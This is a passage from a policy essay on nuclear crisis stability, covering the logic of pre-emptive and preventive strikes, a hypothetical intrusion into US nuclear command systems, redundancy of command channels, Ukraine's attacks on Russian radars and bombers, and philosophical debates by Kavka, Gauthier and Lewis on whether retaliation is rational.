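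Schelling described ways that fear can grow step by step. Two nervous people can frighten each other into shooting without either deciding to, and governments can do something similar with their warning systems. A government that demands less evidence before treating a warning as real will miss fewer attacks but react to more false alarms. If fear leads it to lower that standard, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to lower its own. Both may end up with systems more prone to false alarms than either would choose under an enforceable agreement. Schelling suggested that the richer side might even pay to improve the other's alert system. A state that doubts its orders will get through has another reason to lower its standard of evidence, because it wants to start sending them sooner.

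*Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001), a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, models the same fear as a sequence of moves. Chance decides which of two equally armed sides may strike first, and if that side declines, the other may strike. In one case, each vulnerable missile carries five warheads, and a side's loss is about 0.33 if it strikes first, 0.38 if neither side strikes and 0.74 if it is struck first. If the side with the first move declines, its rival can reduce its own loss by 0.05 by striking, which leaves the first side 0.41 worse off than if it had struck. The first side's main reason to strike is therefore to avoid being struck first.

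The result depends on the odd assumption that each side counts its failure to damage the other as a loss. Without it, inaction would carry no loss and neither side would want to begin. Canavan's more useful finding is that if each side is equally likely to move first, its expected loss in a crisis is about 0.54. That is worse than inaction, so both prefer to stay out until one side puts its chance of moving first above 0.88. An exploit that seemed to guarantee Moscow the first effective blow could raise its estimate past that threshold.

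A first-strike advantage does not have to lead to war. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) identified general conditions under which a crisis remains completely stable even though both sides would do better by striking first than second. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) distinguishes crises by both the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation.

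*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical essay on Schelling, raises a historical objection, finding little evidence that fear of surprise attack has been a main cause of modern wars. The attack on Pearl Harbor followed American demands that both governments knew made war very likely. Most historians now attribute the outbreak of war in 1914 more to deliberate political decisions than to mobilisation timetables. This history is a good reason for the president to ask what Russia would gain politically from a nuclear war before he studies its missile movements. It is weaker evidence that the fear is harmless, because no government in 1914 or 1941 thought it might lose all its means of retaliation within half an hour.

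### The premises of pre-emption

The case for a pre-emptive strike on Russia depends on four premises: an attack is imminent, waiting would mean losing one's own nuclear force, striking first would limit the damage, and the launch order would get through.

Imminence is the hardest to establish. In RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of pre-emptive and preventive war for the US Air Force, the case for attack depends on how certain the threat is and how much better it is to strike first than to be struck. The study describes pre-emptive attacks as quite rare, with Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the standard example. A president should therefore start with a low estimate of the chance that an attack is imminent and ask how much the evidence should change it. If he starts at 2 percent, then to reach 75 percent he would need evidence 147 times as likely to appear if Russia were about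 to attack as if it were not. The dispersed missiles and the intrusion are far weaker evidence than that, since both have other plausible explanations.

An advocate of striking could fairly reply that 2 percent is far too low once diplomacy has collapsed, but a president who starts at 20 percent still needs evidence 12 times as likely under one explanation as under the other. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989), another RAND study, describes in words much the same comparison as Ellsberg's. Davis concluded that, with the forces of the time, going first made sense only for a leader who was absolutely certain the enemy was about to strike. He wanted any discussion of that certainty to include examples of past blunders.

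The claim that waiting would lose the force is much stronger for missiles in silos than for submarines at sea, which could carry out a delayed order. The president can also wait an hour and decide again. The best reply is that Russia chooses when to use its access, so an order that would get through now may not get through in an hour. That is a reason to open more channels as quickly as possible, but it justifies a strike only if an attack is also very likely. Hermann's essay on Soviet–American crisis stability reports wide agreement among specialists that both superpowers would have been safer if each had trusted its command system, as well as its weapons, to survive an attack.

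Striking first might limit the damage, since every Russian missile destroyed on the ground cannot reach an American city. The objection is that enough would survive to destroy the country anyway, especially with the mobile missiles already dispersed, though better means of finding hidden forces could change this. Davis thought a prudent leader of his day would see no real difference between striking first and striking second, because both meant far greater losses than he could accept. This seems to dismiss the difference too quickly, since a strike that cut American deaths from 100 million to 70 million would save 30 million people. A president would have to weigh those lives against the chance that nobody would die if he waited. Striking first also has political drawbacks. According to RAND, Israel decided against pre-empting Egypt in October 1973 because these outweighed considerable military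 advantages.

The case for striking first assumes that the order would get through, which is easy to overlook because an ordinary crisis gives no reason to doubt it. In this crisis, the report that makes the president fear that a later order to retaliate would be blocked is also a reason to doubt that an order to strike now would get through. A partly delivered order might be the worst result. Some American missiles would launch, Russia would know it was under attack, and it could retaliate with many of the weapons that the strike was meant to destroy. An advocate of striking would have to explain to the president why the intruders can block retaliation but not a first strike sent over the same channels. There may be a good explanation, for instance that the intruders' access works only after a satellite has been destroyed.

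### The argument for preventive war

Even if an attack is not imminent, the president can argue for preventive war on the grounds that war will come eventually and is better fought now. RAND notes that international law generally accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence, but usually not preventive ones.

The best-known advocate of preventive war in the early Cold War was John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) describes how he saw the confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. He also thought the game would be played only once, so restraint could not be rewarded in a later round. He concluded that the rational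 policy was for the United States to attack at once.

In 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called offence the only general means of defence in atomic warfare. Field stresses that support for striking first went well beyond a fringe, and that both Truman and Eisenhower seriously considered it. Neither president would approve an unprovoked surprise attack. Advocates of striking first lost the argument in the late 1940s, through the 1950s, and again in the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962.

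Field accepts that, for purely self-interested players, the logic holds as long as there is some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or his will to retaliate. He thinks deterrence worked because people are not purely self-interested. In experiments, many players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma even when they play it only once. But a confrontation is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if striking an enemy who is not going to attack is better than peace (V21 > V11), and some chance of destroying his weapons does not guarantee this. With the numbers used above, peace is worth 0 and an unprovoked strike −60, so a selfish, rational government that expects its enemy to hold back should hold back too.

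Von Neumann's supporters could answer that peace was not worth 0, because it would end in a worse war. Suppose that later war has probability r and is worth −85. Waiting is then worth −85 × r, and a strike worth −60 is better only if r is above 0.71. But around 1950 the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs and limited means of delivering them to the United States, so a strike might have been worth only −10 to the Americans. Striking would then be better if r were above 0.12. Many intelligent people believed that war was more or less inevitable, and they would have found this case for striking first overwhelming.

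Still, the objections are serious. The figure of −10 counts American losses but not the Soviet dead, so it treats a mass killing as a small loss. The estimate of r was a forecast about decades of politics that nobody could check before acting on it. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, which is evidence against those who were nearly certain one would come, though it does not prove that the risk was small. Field observes that advocates of striking first hardly change their advice when the military balance changes. They argue that a stronger country should crush the enemy while it can, and that a weaker one needs the advantage of surprise. In Ellsberg's model, the balance should matter a great deal because it determines how much damage the enemy could still do after being hit.

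A compromised command system is a weaker reason for preventive war than the growth of the Soviet arsenal was, because the United States can repair a vulnerability but could not reverse that growth. If it can get through the next few weeks, the reason for striking may disappear. Once repairs begin, however, Moscow faces its own "use it or lose it" problem, because its exploit will soon stop working. This is a reason to repair the system quietly and quickly, and perhaps to add new channels before closing the vulnerability that the Russians know about.

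### How a leader might come to give the order

Ellsberg's model describes a leader who compares all the outcomes and weights each by its probability. Davis doubted that anyone would decide that way in a nuclear crisis. He wrote nine short scenarios ending in a first strike, compared them with research on errors in reasoning, and used them to sketch rules for computer models of national leaders. He said such models could not be tested against evidence, since no leader has made this decision in an exchange between nuclear powers. The scenarios show how a leader might come to order a first strike, but not how often that would happen. Wargames offer better evidence about what people choose.

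In one scenario, a leader has boarded a flying command post and authorised his forces to launch once an attack is under way. The enemy has destroyed some satellites with nuclear explosions, and communications keep failing. His commanders privately doubt that they could receive a warning, get a decision and send the order in time. The leader does not expect to win or even to survive. He strikes first because it has become the only way to be sure of destroying the enemy. This is the "use it or lose it" argument, except that he is not trying to limit the damage to his own side. His decision follows from his goal, but most people would not share that goal if they thought about it calmly.

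Other scenarios start lower in the chain of command. In one, a submarine captain hears that his homeland is under attack and then loses contact. An enemy submarine is following him, so he fires his missiles against procedure. The attack was a small demonstration and the loss of contact was an accident, but his government concludes that full-scale war has begun and launches the rest of its missiles. In another, a field unit uses nuclear weapons without permission, and its country's leader expects such a violent reply that he attacks before it comes.

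Most of the scenarios involve desperation or fatalism more than hope of gain. Davis traced them to a few dangerous ideas: that total war is inevitable and close, that the enemy will almost certainly strike if we don't, and that striking second would be far worse than striking first. Any of these could be true, but people under stress may come to believe them on poor evidence and then dismiss whatever doesn't fit, including signs that the enemy wants to stop.

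Davis also expected leaders to swing between best and worst cases. They might reject one option because of its worst possible result, then seize on another because of its best. In the numbers for a compromise that spares today's strike, the worst result of waiting is −100 and the best result of striking is −60. A president who compared only those two figures would strike even if he thought the chance of an attack was 1 percent.

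The way staff present information could also push a leader toward striking first. Davis drew a hypothetical military chart in which striking first destroys noticeably more enemy targets than striking second. A second chart shows that deaths in the leader's own country would be far above anything he could accept under either option. A leader who sees only the first chart may think that striking second is the main danger. Davis wanted staff to prepare displays that directly counter dangerous ideas, and wanted leaders to discuss these choices privately with close advisers long before a crisis.

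He was not especially pessimistic about any single crisis. Political leaders seldom defer to technical military calculations, they tend to consult widely, and they badly want to avoid losing even a small part of their country. But he pointed out that a small risk becomes large if states take it often enough. A 1 percent chance of a first strike in each crisis becomes about an 18 percent chance of at least one over twenty crises.

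Davis mostly advised making it less frightening to go second, with forces and command arrangements that could survive an attack. He thought that plans to launch within minutes of a warning could have the opposite effect, because commanders who doubted they could launch in time might start to see a first strike as the only reliable way to carry out the plan. Pre-delegating launch authority would reduce the pressure to go first, but Davis worried that commanders might not give the authority back and might have to decide with worse information than the leader would have had.

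## What speaks for waiting?

Davis's advice to make going second less frightening applies to the years before a crisis. The president in the European case has hours or days, and if he doesn't strike, he still has to choose what to do instead. He can repair the command system and say nothing, hold fire until an attack has landed, negotiate while the threat remains, or capitulate. All of these leave a chance that nobody uses a nuclear weapon, but some have far worse consequences than others.

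### Four ways of not striking

Quietly repairing the system has the fewest drawbacks. Engineers close the vulnerability, nobody loses face, and Moscow sees nothing alarming. Repairs also take time, and the delay itself can help. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable at which one panellist argued that a slow response to a possible escalation can calm it, because diplomacy through human channels leaves more room for restraint.

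If the president keeps the repair secret, Moscow may go on believing that its exploit works. It might then attack because it expects no retaliation, and the repair would have preserved the American ability to retaliate but failed to prevent the attack. The president should therefore probably tell Moscow that he has found the intruders, but only once new channels are open, since an earlier announcement would confirm his weakness. Some doubt will remain, because engineers who have found one piece of malware cannot prove that there isn't another.

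A president who waits for a nuclear detonation before deciding whether to retaliate cannot start a nuclear war because a faulty satellite reported an attack. By the time he decides, he knows that the attack is real, roughly how large it is and probably who launched it. One detonation over the ocean and 500 on missile silos call for different responses. But the attack may kill millions of people, including him, and any retaliation would depend on a damaged command system. Waiting makes sense only if much of the nuclear force would survive, along with someone authorized to use it.

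Negotiating under threat might end the crisis before any of that happens. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba. Both leaders gave something up because the alternative was worse, though neither had found intruders in his command system. But negotiating this way rewards the rival for making a threat. He may have been bluffing, and he may demand more later.

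Capitulating means ending resistance on the rival's terms. The best argument for it is that deaths are permanent, whereas a country can recover from a political defeat, as France did after 1940. How bad capitulation is depends on the victor, who may murder or enslave people who have surrendered. It would also be an absurd response to an exploit that might not work. A president would have reason to consider it only if he were nearly sure that an attack was coming and that he could neither prevent it nor retaliate.

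### The surrender controversy of 1958

American politicians once tried to stop officials from studying surrender. In August 1958 Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general who wrote for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, reported that an agency working for the Pentagon was studying when surrender would be better than continuing a lost war. President Eisenhower was furious. Many people in Washington assumed Phillips meant *Strategic Surrender*, a new book by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND.

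Few of them had read *Strategic Surrender*. Amrine (1958), in a review of the same title, explained that most of the book was a history of four surrenders in the Second World War, those of France, Italy, Germany and Japan. RAND said that the book never discussed an American surrender.

Senator Richard Russell of Georgia proposed an amendment that barred the government from paying anyone to study or plan how, when or in what circumstances it should surrender the country to a foreign power. According to American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004), a vote in favour implied that someone had been planning a surrender, while a vote against looked like a willingness to surrender. Several senators called the amendment unnecessary but voted for it anyway. It passed by 88 votes to 2, after a full day of debate on what Time called "the year's silliest issue". The ban is still in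 the United States Code, as FindLaw's *Study or plan of surrender; use of appropriations* shows.

The senators' concern had some basis. In *More About Strategic Surrender*, a letter published that November, Phillips said he had meant a different study, by an agency he still would not name. He quoted a senator's account of a Pentagon briefing, which described an overall study of nuclear war that included the conditions under which either side might have to surrender.

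Kecskemeti saw surrender as a bargain in which both sides agree to skip the last round of fighting. The loser can offer to spare the winner the losses it would suffer in that round. In 1940 France kept part of its sovereignty this way, and Germany avoided further operations. After a full-scale nuclear attack, the loser might have nothing left to offer, because nobody could hand over control of a society that had stopped functioning.

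An Air Force general used numbers to make a similar argument to Phillips. If a surprise attack destroyed three-quarters of the American bomber force, the United States would then lose ten cities for every Soviet city destroyed. He thought it could still bargain, but only while it had some means to resist. Both arguments suggest that a government that is going to make concessions should make them before it is attacked. They also suggest that the president in the European crisis is in a strong bargaining position, because his weapons are intact and Moscow cannot be sure that an outage would last.

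The law probably does not stop officials from studying concessions in Europe, since it refers to surrendering "this country and its people". Oddly, though, it bars the government from paying anyone to prepare an option for surrender, even though the president's briefcase contains options for nuclear war.

### Why one break-in rarely removes all retaliation

Waiting is fairly safe when an attacker would have to disable many separate parts of a command system at once to prevent retaliation. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system. Its messages can travel by telephone line, undersea cable, radio or satellite. Its command aircraft include the E-4B, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes as a survivable command centre, and the E-6B,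 which relays orders to submarines.

From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept at least one command aircraft airborne at all times, so that it could control its land-based missiles even after an attack on their control centres, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Air Force Moving to Take Navy’s ‘Looking Glass’ Mission* (2026). The aircraft no longer fly around the clock, so a surprise attack might catch them on the ground, but a president who has just discovered an intrusion can order them into the air.

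An invented example shows how much such backups help. Suppose an order can reach a submarine over five channels, and the intruders have an even chance of blocking each one. If the channels fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent.

The channels are unlikely to be fully independent, though. If there is also a 10 percent chance that a single flaw, perhaps in software that encodes every message, disables all of them, the chance of total failure rises to about 13 percent. Adding a sixth channel that uses the same software lowers this only to 11 percent, while adding one that works without the software lowers it to 6 percent, even if the intruders have an even chance of blocking that one too.

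These numbers are more discouraging for an attacker. Even with a 13 percent chance of total failure, the launch order would get through about seven times in eight, and a single American submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each. Moscow would also need the outage to last, because a surviving submarine can fire days later. Unless new sensors make submarines much easier to find, a break-in would have to be extraordinarily thorough to make a first strike safe.

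Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question how much of the communications network would survive an attack. The Pentagon is also moving parts of it onto internet-like networks and digital services, which may be unproven under such conditions. This could add channels but also make them more likely to share a flaw.

Waiting is much more dangerous for a state with a small, exposed arsenal that only its leader can order into use. If it has 12 missiles in places the enemy knows, and an attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance that none survives is about 28 percent. If there is also an even chance that the leader is dead or cut off, the chance of no retaliation rises to 64 percent. The leader can reduce that risk by launching on warning or delegating launch authority in advance, but both make a launch by mistake more likely. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic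 Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, expect fears about second-strike capability to push some states towards launch on warning.

A small arsenal creates this danger when an enemy can both find the weapons and cut off the leader who can order their use. Britain's arsenal is also small, but one of its submarines is always hidden at sea, and the captain has a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed. A stronger rival has a selfish reason to leave a more vulnerable leader's communications alone, since that leader may fire if he thinks he is about to lose them.

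### The attacks on Russia's radars and bombers

Ukraine has twice attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces or their warning system, which gives some evidence of how a nuclear-armed state reacts to such attacks. In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck early-warning radar sites at Armavir, east of Crimea, and Orsk, near Kazakhstan. The War Zone thought the Armavir strike was the first of its kind on a site linked to Russia's strategic defence. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reported that satellite images showed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir but none to the radar at Orsk. *Early warning*, a 2026 list of Russian radars, describes both sites as operational, though outsiders can't easily confirm whether the Armavir radars are working again.

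Ukrainian officials said that the radars monitored their forces. Acton calculated that this was mostly wrong. The Armavir radar could detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only over a narrow part of southern Ukraine, including Crimea, and the Orsk radar faces the wrong way to be of much use. Washington agreed that the sites played no part in the war and raised its concerns with Kyiv. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of irresponsibly failing to prevent the attacks.

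On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers in Operation Spider's Web. It smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near the bombers' bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) counts five targeted bases, one of which escaped because the munitions exploded on the way.

Independent counts of the aircraft Russia lost are much lower than the 41 that Ukraine said it had hit. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counts seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four Tu-22M3 intermediate-range bombers and a cargo plane. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* found 15 destroyed aircraft in satellite images and possible evidence of up to 23 in drone footage. American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers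 than claimed*. Russia had perhaps 52 Tu-95MS bombers in service, so on Liang's count it lost about 13 percent of them.

The public evidence does not show how much AI contributed. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* calls the drones "AI-powered", while Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says that people operated them remotely. These accounts could both be true if pilots flew the drones and software helped when the signal was poor.

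Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack, although its declared conditions for doing so include attacks on facilities that its nuclear forces need to retaliate. After Spider's Web, Donald Trump said Vladimir Putin had told him that Russia would have to respond, and within days Russia fired a large wave of missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities. It had been bombing those cities for more than three years, so it is hard to tell how much of this was retaliation. Russia answered with conventional force, so this was not strictly a case of passive acceptance.

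The two cases are good evidence that damage to nuclear-related systems does not automatically lead to nuclear use, but they are weak evidence about the European crisis. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so its drones could not have been preparing the way for a Ukrainian nuclear first strike. Russia could see what it had lost, its submarines and land-based missiles were untouched, and it had no reason to doubt that its launch orders would get through. The president in the European crisis, by contrast, faces a nuclear-armed rival and does not know how much of his system still works.

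Russia might also be less patient about a radar that faces north, towards the route of American land-based missiles. Russia's satellites may not provide much backup. In December 2025, Podvig reported in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one early-warning satellite seemed to be operational, though he later wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet".

### Does waiting invite further attacks?

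An opponent of waiting could interpret the Russian case differently. Russia did little after the attacks on its radars, and a year later Ukraine was destroying its bombers. On this view, a rival that gains from one intrusion will try another, and other states will notice that intrusions work. Each concession weakens the victim, until it has to fight from a worse position or give up.

The Russian example is less convincing than it looks. Ukraine said it had prepared Spider's Web for a year and a half, which means planning began before the radar strikes. The bombers were also launching cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had a strong reason to destroy them regardless of how Russia reacted in 2024.

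Repairing a vulnerability also limits how often a rival can use the same threat. Once American engineers have closed it, Moscow needs a new exploit before it can demand anything else. This argument fails if Moscow already has several exploits, or if the engineers miss the critical vulnerability. A president who makes concessions to gain time therefore has to use that time to find and repair the weaknesses Moscow could exploit.

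The arithmetic of the critical risk shows how far the objection goes. If the compromise would block later retaliation but not a launch today, the president should strike only if he puts the chance of an attack above 0.75. That figure assumed that peace was worth 0. Concessions make peace worth less, which lowers the threshold:

| Value of waiting if no attack comes | Threshold for striking |
|---|---|
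| 0 (no concessions) | 0.75 |
| −10 | 0.71 |
| −30 | 0.60 |
| −50 | 0.33 |
| −60 (as bad as a successful first strike) | 0 |

A concession worth −10 is a serious loss, since the president would accept a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome to avoid it, but it hardly changes the decision. The objection is strong only when waiting is expected to be almost as bad as a nuclear war, either because the rival demands something like conquest or because many smaller demands will follow. In the 1958 debate, two senators said that it was better to be "destroyed than surrender". Anyone who ranks the outcomes that way should prefer a first strike to capitulation, even against an enemy who has no plan to attack. The senators probably did not mean this.

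### Making waiting safer

Before a crisis begins, governments can lower the risk of waiting. One way is a fail-safe review, an independent check on whether nuclear weapons and their command system are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Berghofer (2025) explains in *Guarding the unthinkable* that the US Air Force was using the term "fail safe" by 1958, for a plan under which bombers would take off on alert but not continue to their targets without a specific order. She knows of only two comprehensive reviews, both American.

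The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) campaigns for all nuclear-armed states to hold failsafe reviews. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the US review that ended in 1992. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds compelling evidence that this review led the Navy to put coded locks on its ballistic missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997. Such locks should stop a captain like the one in Davis's scenario from firing because he has lost contact. They also make the submarine more dependent on communication links that intruders might block, so a review that tightens the locks ought to strengthen the links too.

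Congress ordered another review in the defence act for 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace and space. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, although Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that no briefing had taken place. The government has not published the findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has acted on them. NTI argues that AI will make future reviews harder, because earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

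Non-digital backups address the problem of shared flaws. Malware cannot spread to a paper codebook or an analogue telephone circuit. During the Cold War the United States also had a rocket that could broadcast launch orders from the sky if leaders had no other way to send them. But an enemy can cut a wire or jam a radio, and crews need regular practice with the equipment. Backups also add to the already high cost of NC3. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion sustaining and modernising it from 2025 through 2034.

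Hotlines let leaders ask about an ambiguous event before they act on it. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The 1992 review recommended crisis links among more than two countries. The Institute for Security and Technology now runs CATALINK, a project to make such communications more secure and reliable.

A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if a Russian leader did answer, he would deny preparing an attack if he were planning one. The president could still learn something by asking for an action that would be awkward for an attacker, such as returning some of the dispersed missiles to base. Because AI can imitate voices, a familiar voice no longer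 proves who is calling, but leaders could agree in advance on codes to identify each other.

Acton's proposal would only restrict who can approve attacks on NC3. A more ambitious idea is for nuclear-armed states to promise not to attack one another's NC3 at all. India and Pakistan set a partial precedent in 1988 when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. Reactors are easier to list than a command network because they stay in one place. If Washington listed the satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, it would be asking Russia to spare them in a conventional war, but if it left them off, the ban would not cover the attacks most likely to be misunderstood.

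Verification is even harder. An exploit may be no more than a few files and some knowledge of a rival's network, so no inspector could confirm that Russia does not have one. Washington could search its own network for intruders, but spies and attackers look much alike there. A ban that allowed spying would therefore leave much of the ambiguity in place, and neither side would be likely to obey one that prohibited it.

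Even an unverifiable promise might help, because it would give commanders and lawyers a reason to refuse risky operations. As with Acton's proposal, though, any intrusion that still occurred would look more hostile. A promise between nuclear-armed states would also not cover other states. Su and colleagues warn that AI-enabled conventional weapons give states without nuclear arms new ways to threaten NC3, and a Russian–American ban would not have bound Ukraine when it attacked Armavir.

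## Why retaliate once deterrence has failed?

Suppose the president in the European crisis waits, and Russia destroys several American cities, but one channel to the submarines still works. The threat to retaliate existed to prevent this attack, and it has failed. Carrying it out now would kill millions of Russians, most of whom had no say in the decision, and would not bring back any of the Americans killed. But if Moscow had expected the president to reason this way, it would have had much less to fear from attacking.

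### Kavka's paradoxes

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It cannot safely bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose the bluff. Kavka called this a special deterrent situation, in which the defender correctly believes four things:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, the defender probably has to form a real intention to harm innocent people in return.
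- The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- Both the attack and the retaliation would do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the attack, or less.
- If the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka added one moral assumption. When a catastrophe and grave injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as this carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. His first paradox then follows:

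1. Retaliating would be wrong, by the fourth condition.
2. Forming the intention to retaliate has by far the best expected consequences, by the first three.
3. So forming the intention is right, by the moral assumption.
4. It can therefore be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do.

This contradicts the principle, which most moralists have taken for granted, that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. Kavka thought the principle works in ordinary life because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the defender never performs the act.

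His second paradox is that a good and rational leader could not form the intention to retaliate. Such a leader accepts that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive, and a rational person does not plan to act against reasons he accepts as conclusive. He could promise himself that he would retaliate, but he would know that he wasn't going to. The third paradox is that he might therefore have a duty to corrupt himself, perhaps through some kind of re-education that made him care more about retribution than about innocent lives. Or he could hand the decision to vengeful people or to a machine. The Soviet Perimeter system and North Korea's law on automatic launch resemble this kind of delegation.

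Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), argued against people who condemn nuclear war on cities but want to keep the weapons as a deterrent. He kept the principle that Kavka gave up, and argued that a government willing to massacre civilians is already doing something gravely wrong, even if it never has to do it. The obvious reply is that a leader who refuses to make the threat, when it really is the only way to prevent a nuclear attack, puts his own virtue ahead of other people's safety. But Kavka's conclusion depends on his four conditions, and he conceded that few real situations meet them, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working.

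### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

David Gauthier asked whether retaliation could be rational, setting morality aside. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack is worth −90 to the victim if it does not retaliate and −100 if it does, since retaliation brings more fallout and perhaps more strikes. A real intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from 10 percent to 1 percent. Forming the intention therefore has an expected value of −1, compared with −9 for not forming it. Once the attack has happened, though, retaliating leaves the victim 10 worse off and gains nothing.

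In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier argued that a rational leader would retaliate anyway. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is rational to adopt whatever intention best serves one's aims, and here that is the intention to retaliate.
2. Nobody can rationally intend an act that he knows would be irrational.
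3. The intention deters only if the person who has it would tend to act on it.
4. So retaliating must be rational too, even though it makes things worse at the time, because it carries out an intention that was rational to adopt.

Under this argument, the leader may change his mind if circumstances change in a way he did not foresee. The failure of the threat is not such a change, because he already allowed for it when he formed the intention.

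Kavka and Gauthier both accepted the second premise. Kavka was sure that retaliation would be irrational, so he concluded that a rational leader couldn't intend it, whereas Gauthier concluded that retaliating must be rational because he was sure that intending to retaliate was.

MacIntosh describes an objection by Mark Vorobej, who accepted for the sake of argument that an act is rational if it expresses the best disposition to have. The best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but once the attack has happened nothing remains to deter, so the best disposition is not to retaliate. A leader who follows Gauthier's rule should therefore change his disposition when the missiles land, and if he can foresee that change, he never intended to retaliate. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected on more practical grounds that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment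 ensures retaliation.

Gauthier eventually gave up the argument. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that a rational person carries out a commitment only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never made it. He applied the test to a puzzle of Kavka's, in which a rich scholar will pay you a million dollars tonight if you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink. Gauthier thought you should drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

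A failed threat brings no such benefit. Carrying it out might still pass the test as part of a policy, as when a firm loses money by punishing one rival's price cut but gains overall because other rivals keep their prices up. Gauthier's "apocalyptic" threats cannot pass, because if one fails, the disaster outweighs everything the policy ever gained. A rational person therefore cannot sincerely make such a threat. This seems right about retaliation that would complete the destruction of the victim's own country, but a limited reply to a limited attack could still pass.

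### Lewis's answer

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, thought Gauthier had created a problem by insisting that an intention and the act it leads to must be judged alike. For Lewis, forming the intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He also saw no need for a single verdict on crews who protect their country by being ready to commit a massacre, since he considered them a strange mixture of good and evil.

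Lewis also thought that the paradox was irrelevant to real nuclear deterrence, because it assumes a leader who knows that retaliation would be useless. After a large attack, the president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of his country would survive or what weapons the enemy had left. A counterattack might be futile or the only way to save what remained. Lewis wanted leaders and crews to intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right at the time. He thought the prospect of such retaliation was frightening enough to deter anyone, since even a careful strike on missile bases would destroy much more than missiles.

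American war plans included "massive attack options", which seem like the pointless vengeance that Lewis condemned. Lewis replied that planners prepare many options that no president means to use. But Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, thought that real governments did keep all-out retaliation in reserve in case everything else failed. Kroon also argued that a fully rational leader can form the intention to retaliate this way.

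Lewis's position is the most useful to a president because it lets him ask his staff what a counterattack would achieve, instead of having to solve a puzzle about intentions. But it depends on the more modest threat being enough to deter. If an enemy would attack unless it expected its cities to be destroyed, the paradox returns.

### What could retaliation still achieve?

The most concrete reason to retaliate is to destroy weapons that Russia has not yet fired. Suppose Russia has held back enough weapons to kill 50 million Americans. A counterattack would destroy 40 percent of those weapons, but there would then be an 80 percent chance that Russia fires the rest. The expected number of further American deaths would be 0.8 × 30 million, or 24 million. If the president holds fire, the expected number is 50 million multiplied by the chance that Russia fires anyway. With these invented figures,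 and leaving out Russian deaths, retaliating reduces expected American deaths only if that chance is above 48 percent. The case for retaliating is also weaker if the targets are empty silos or mobile missiles that have moved.

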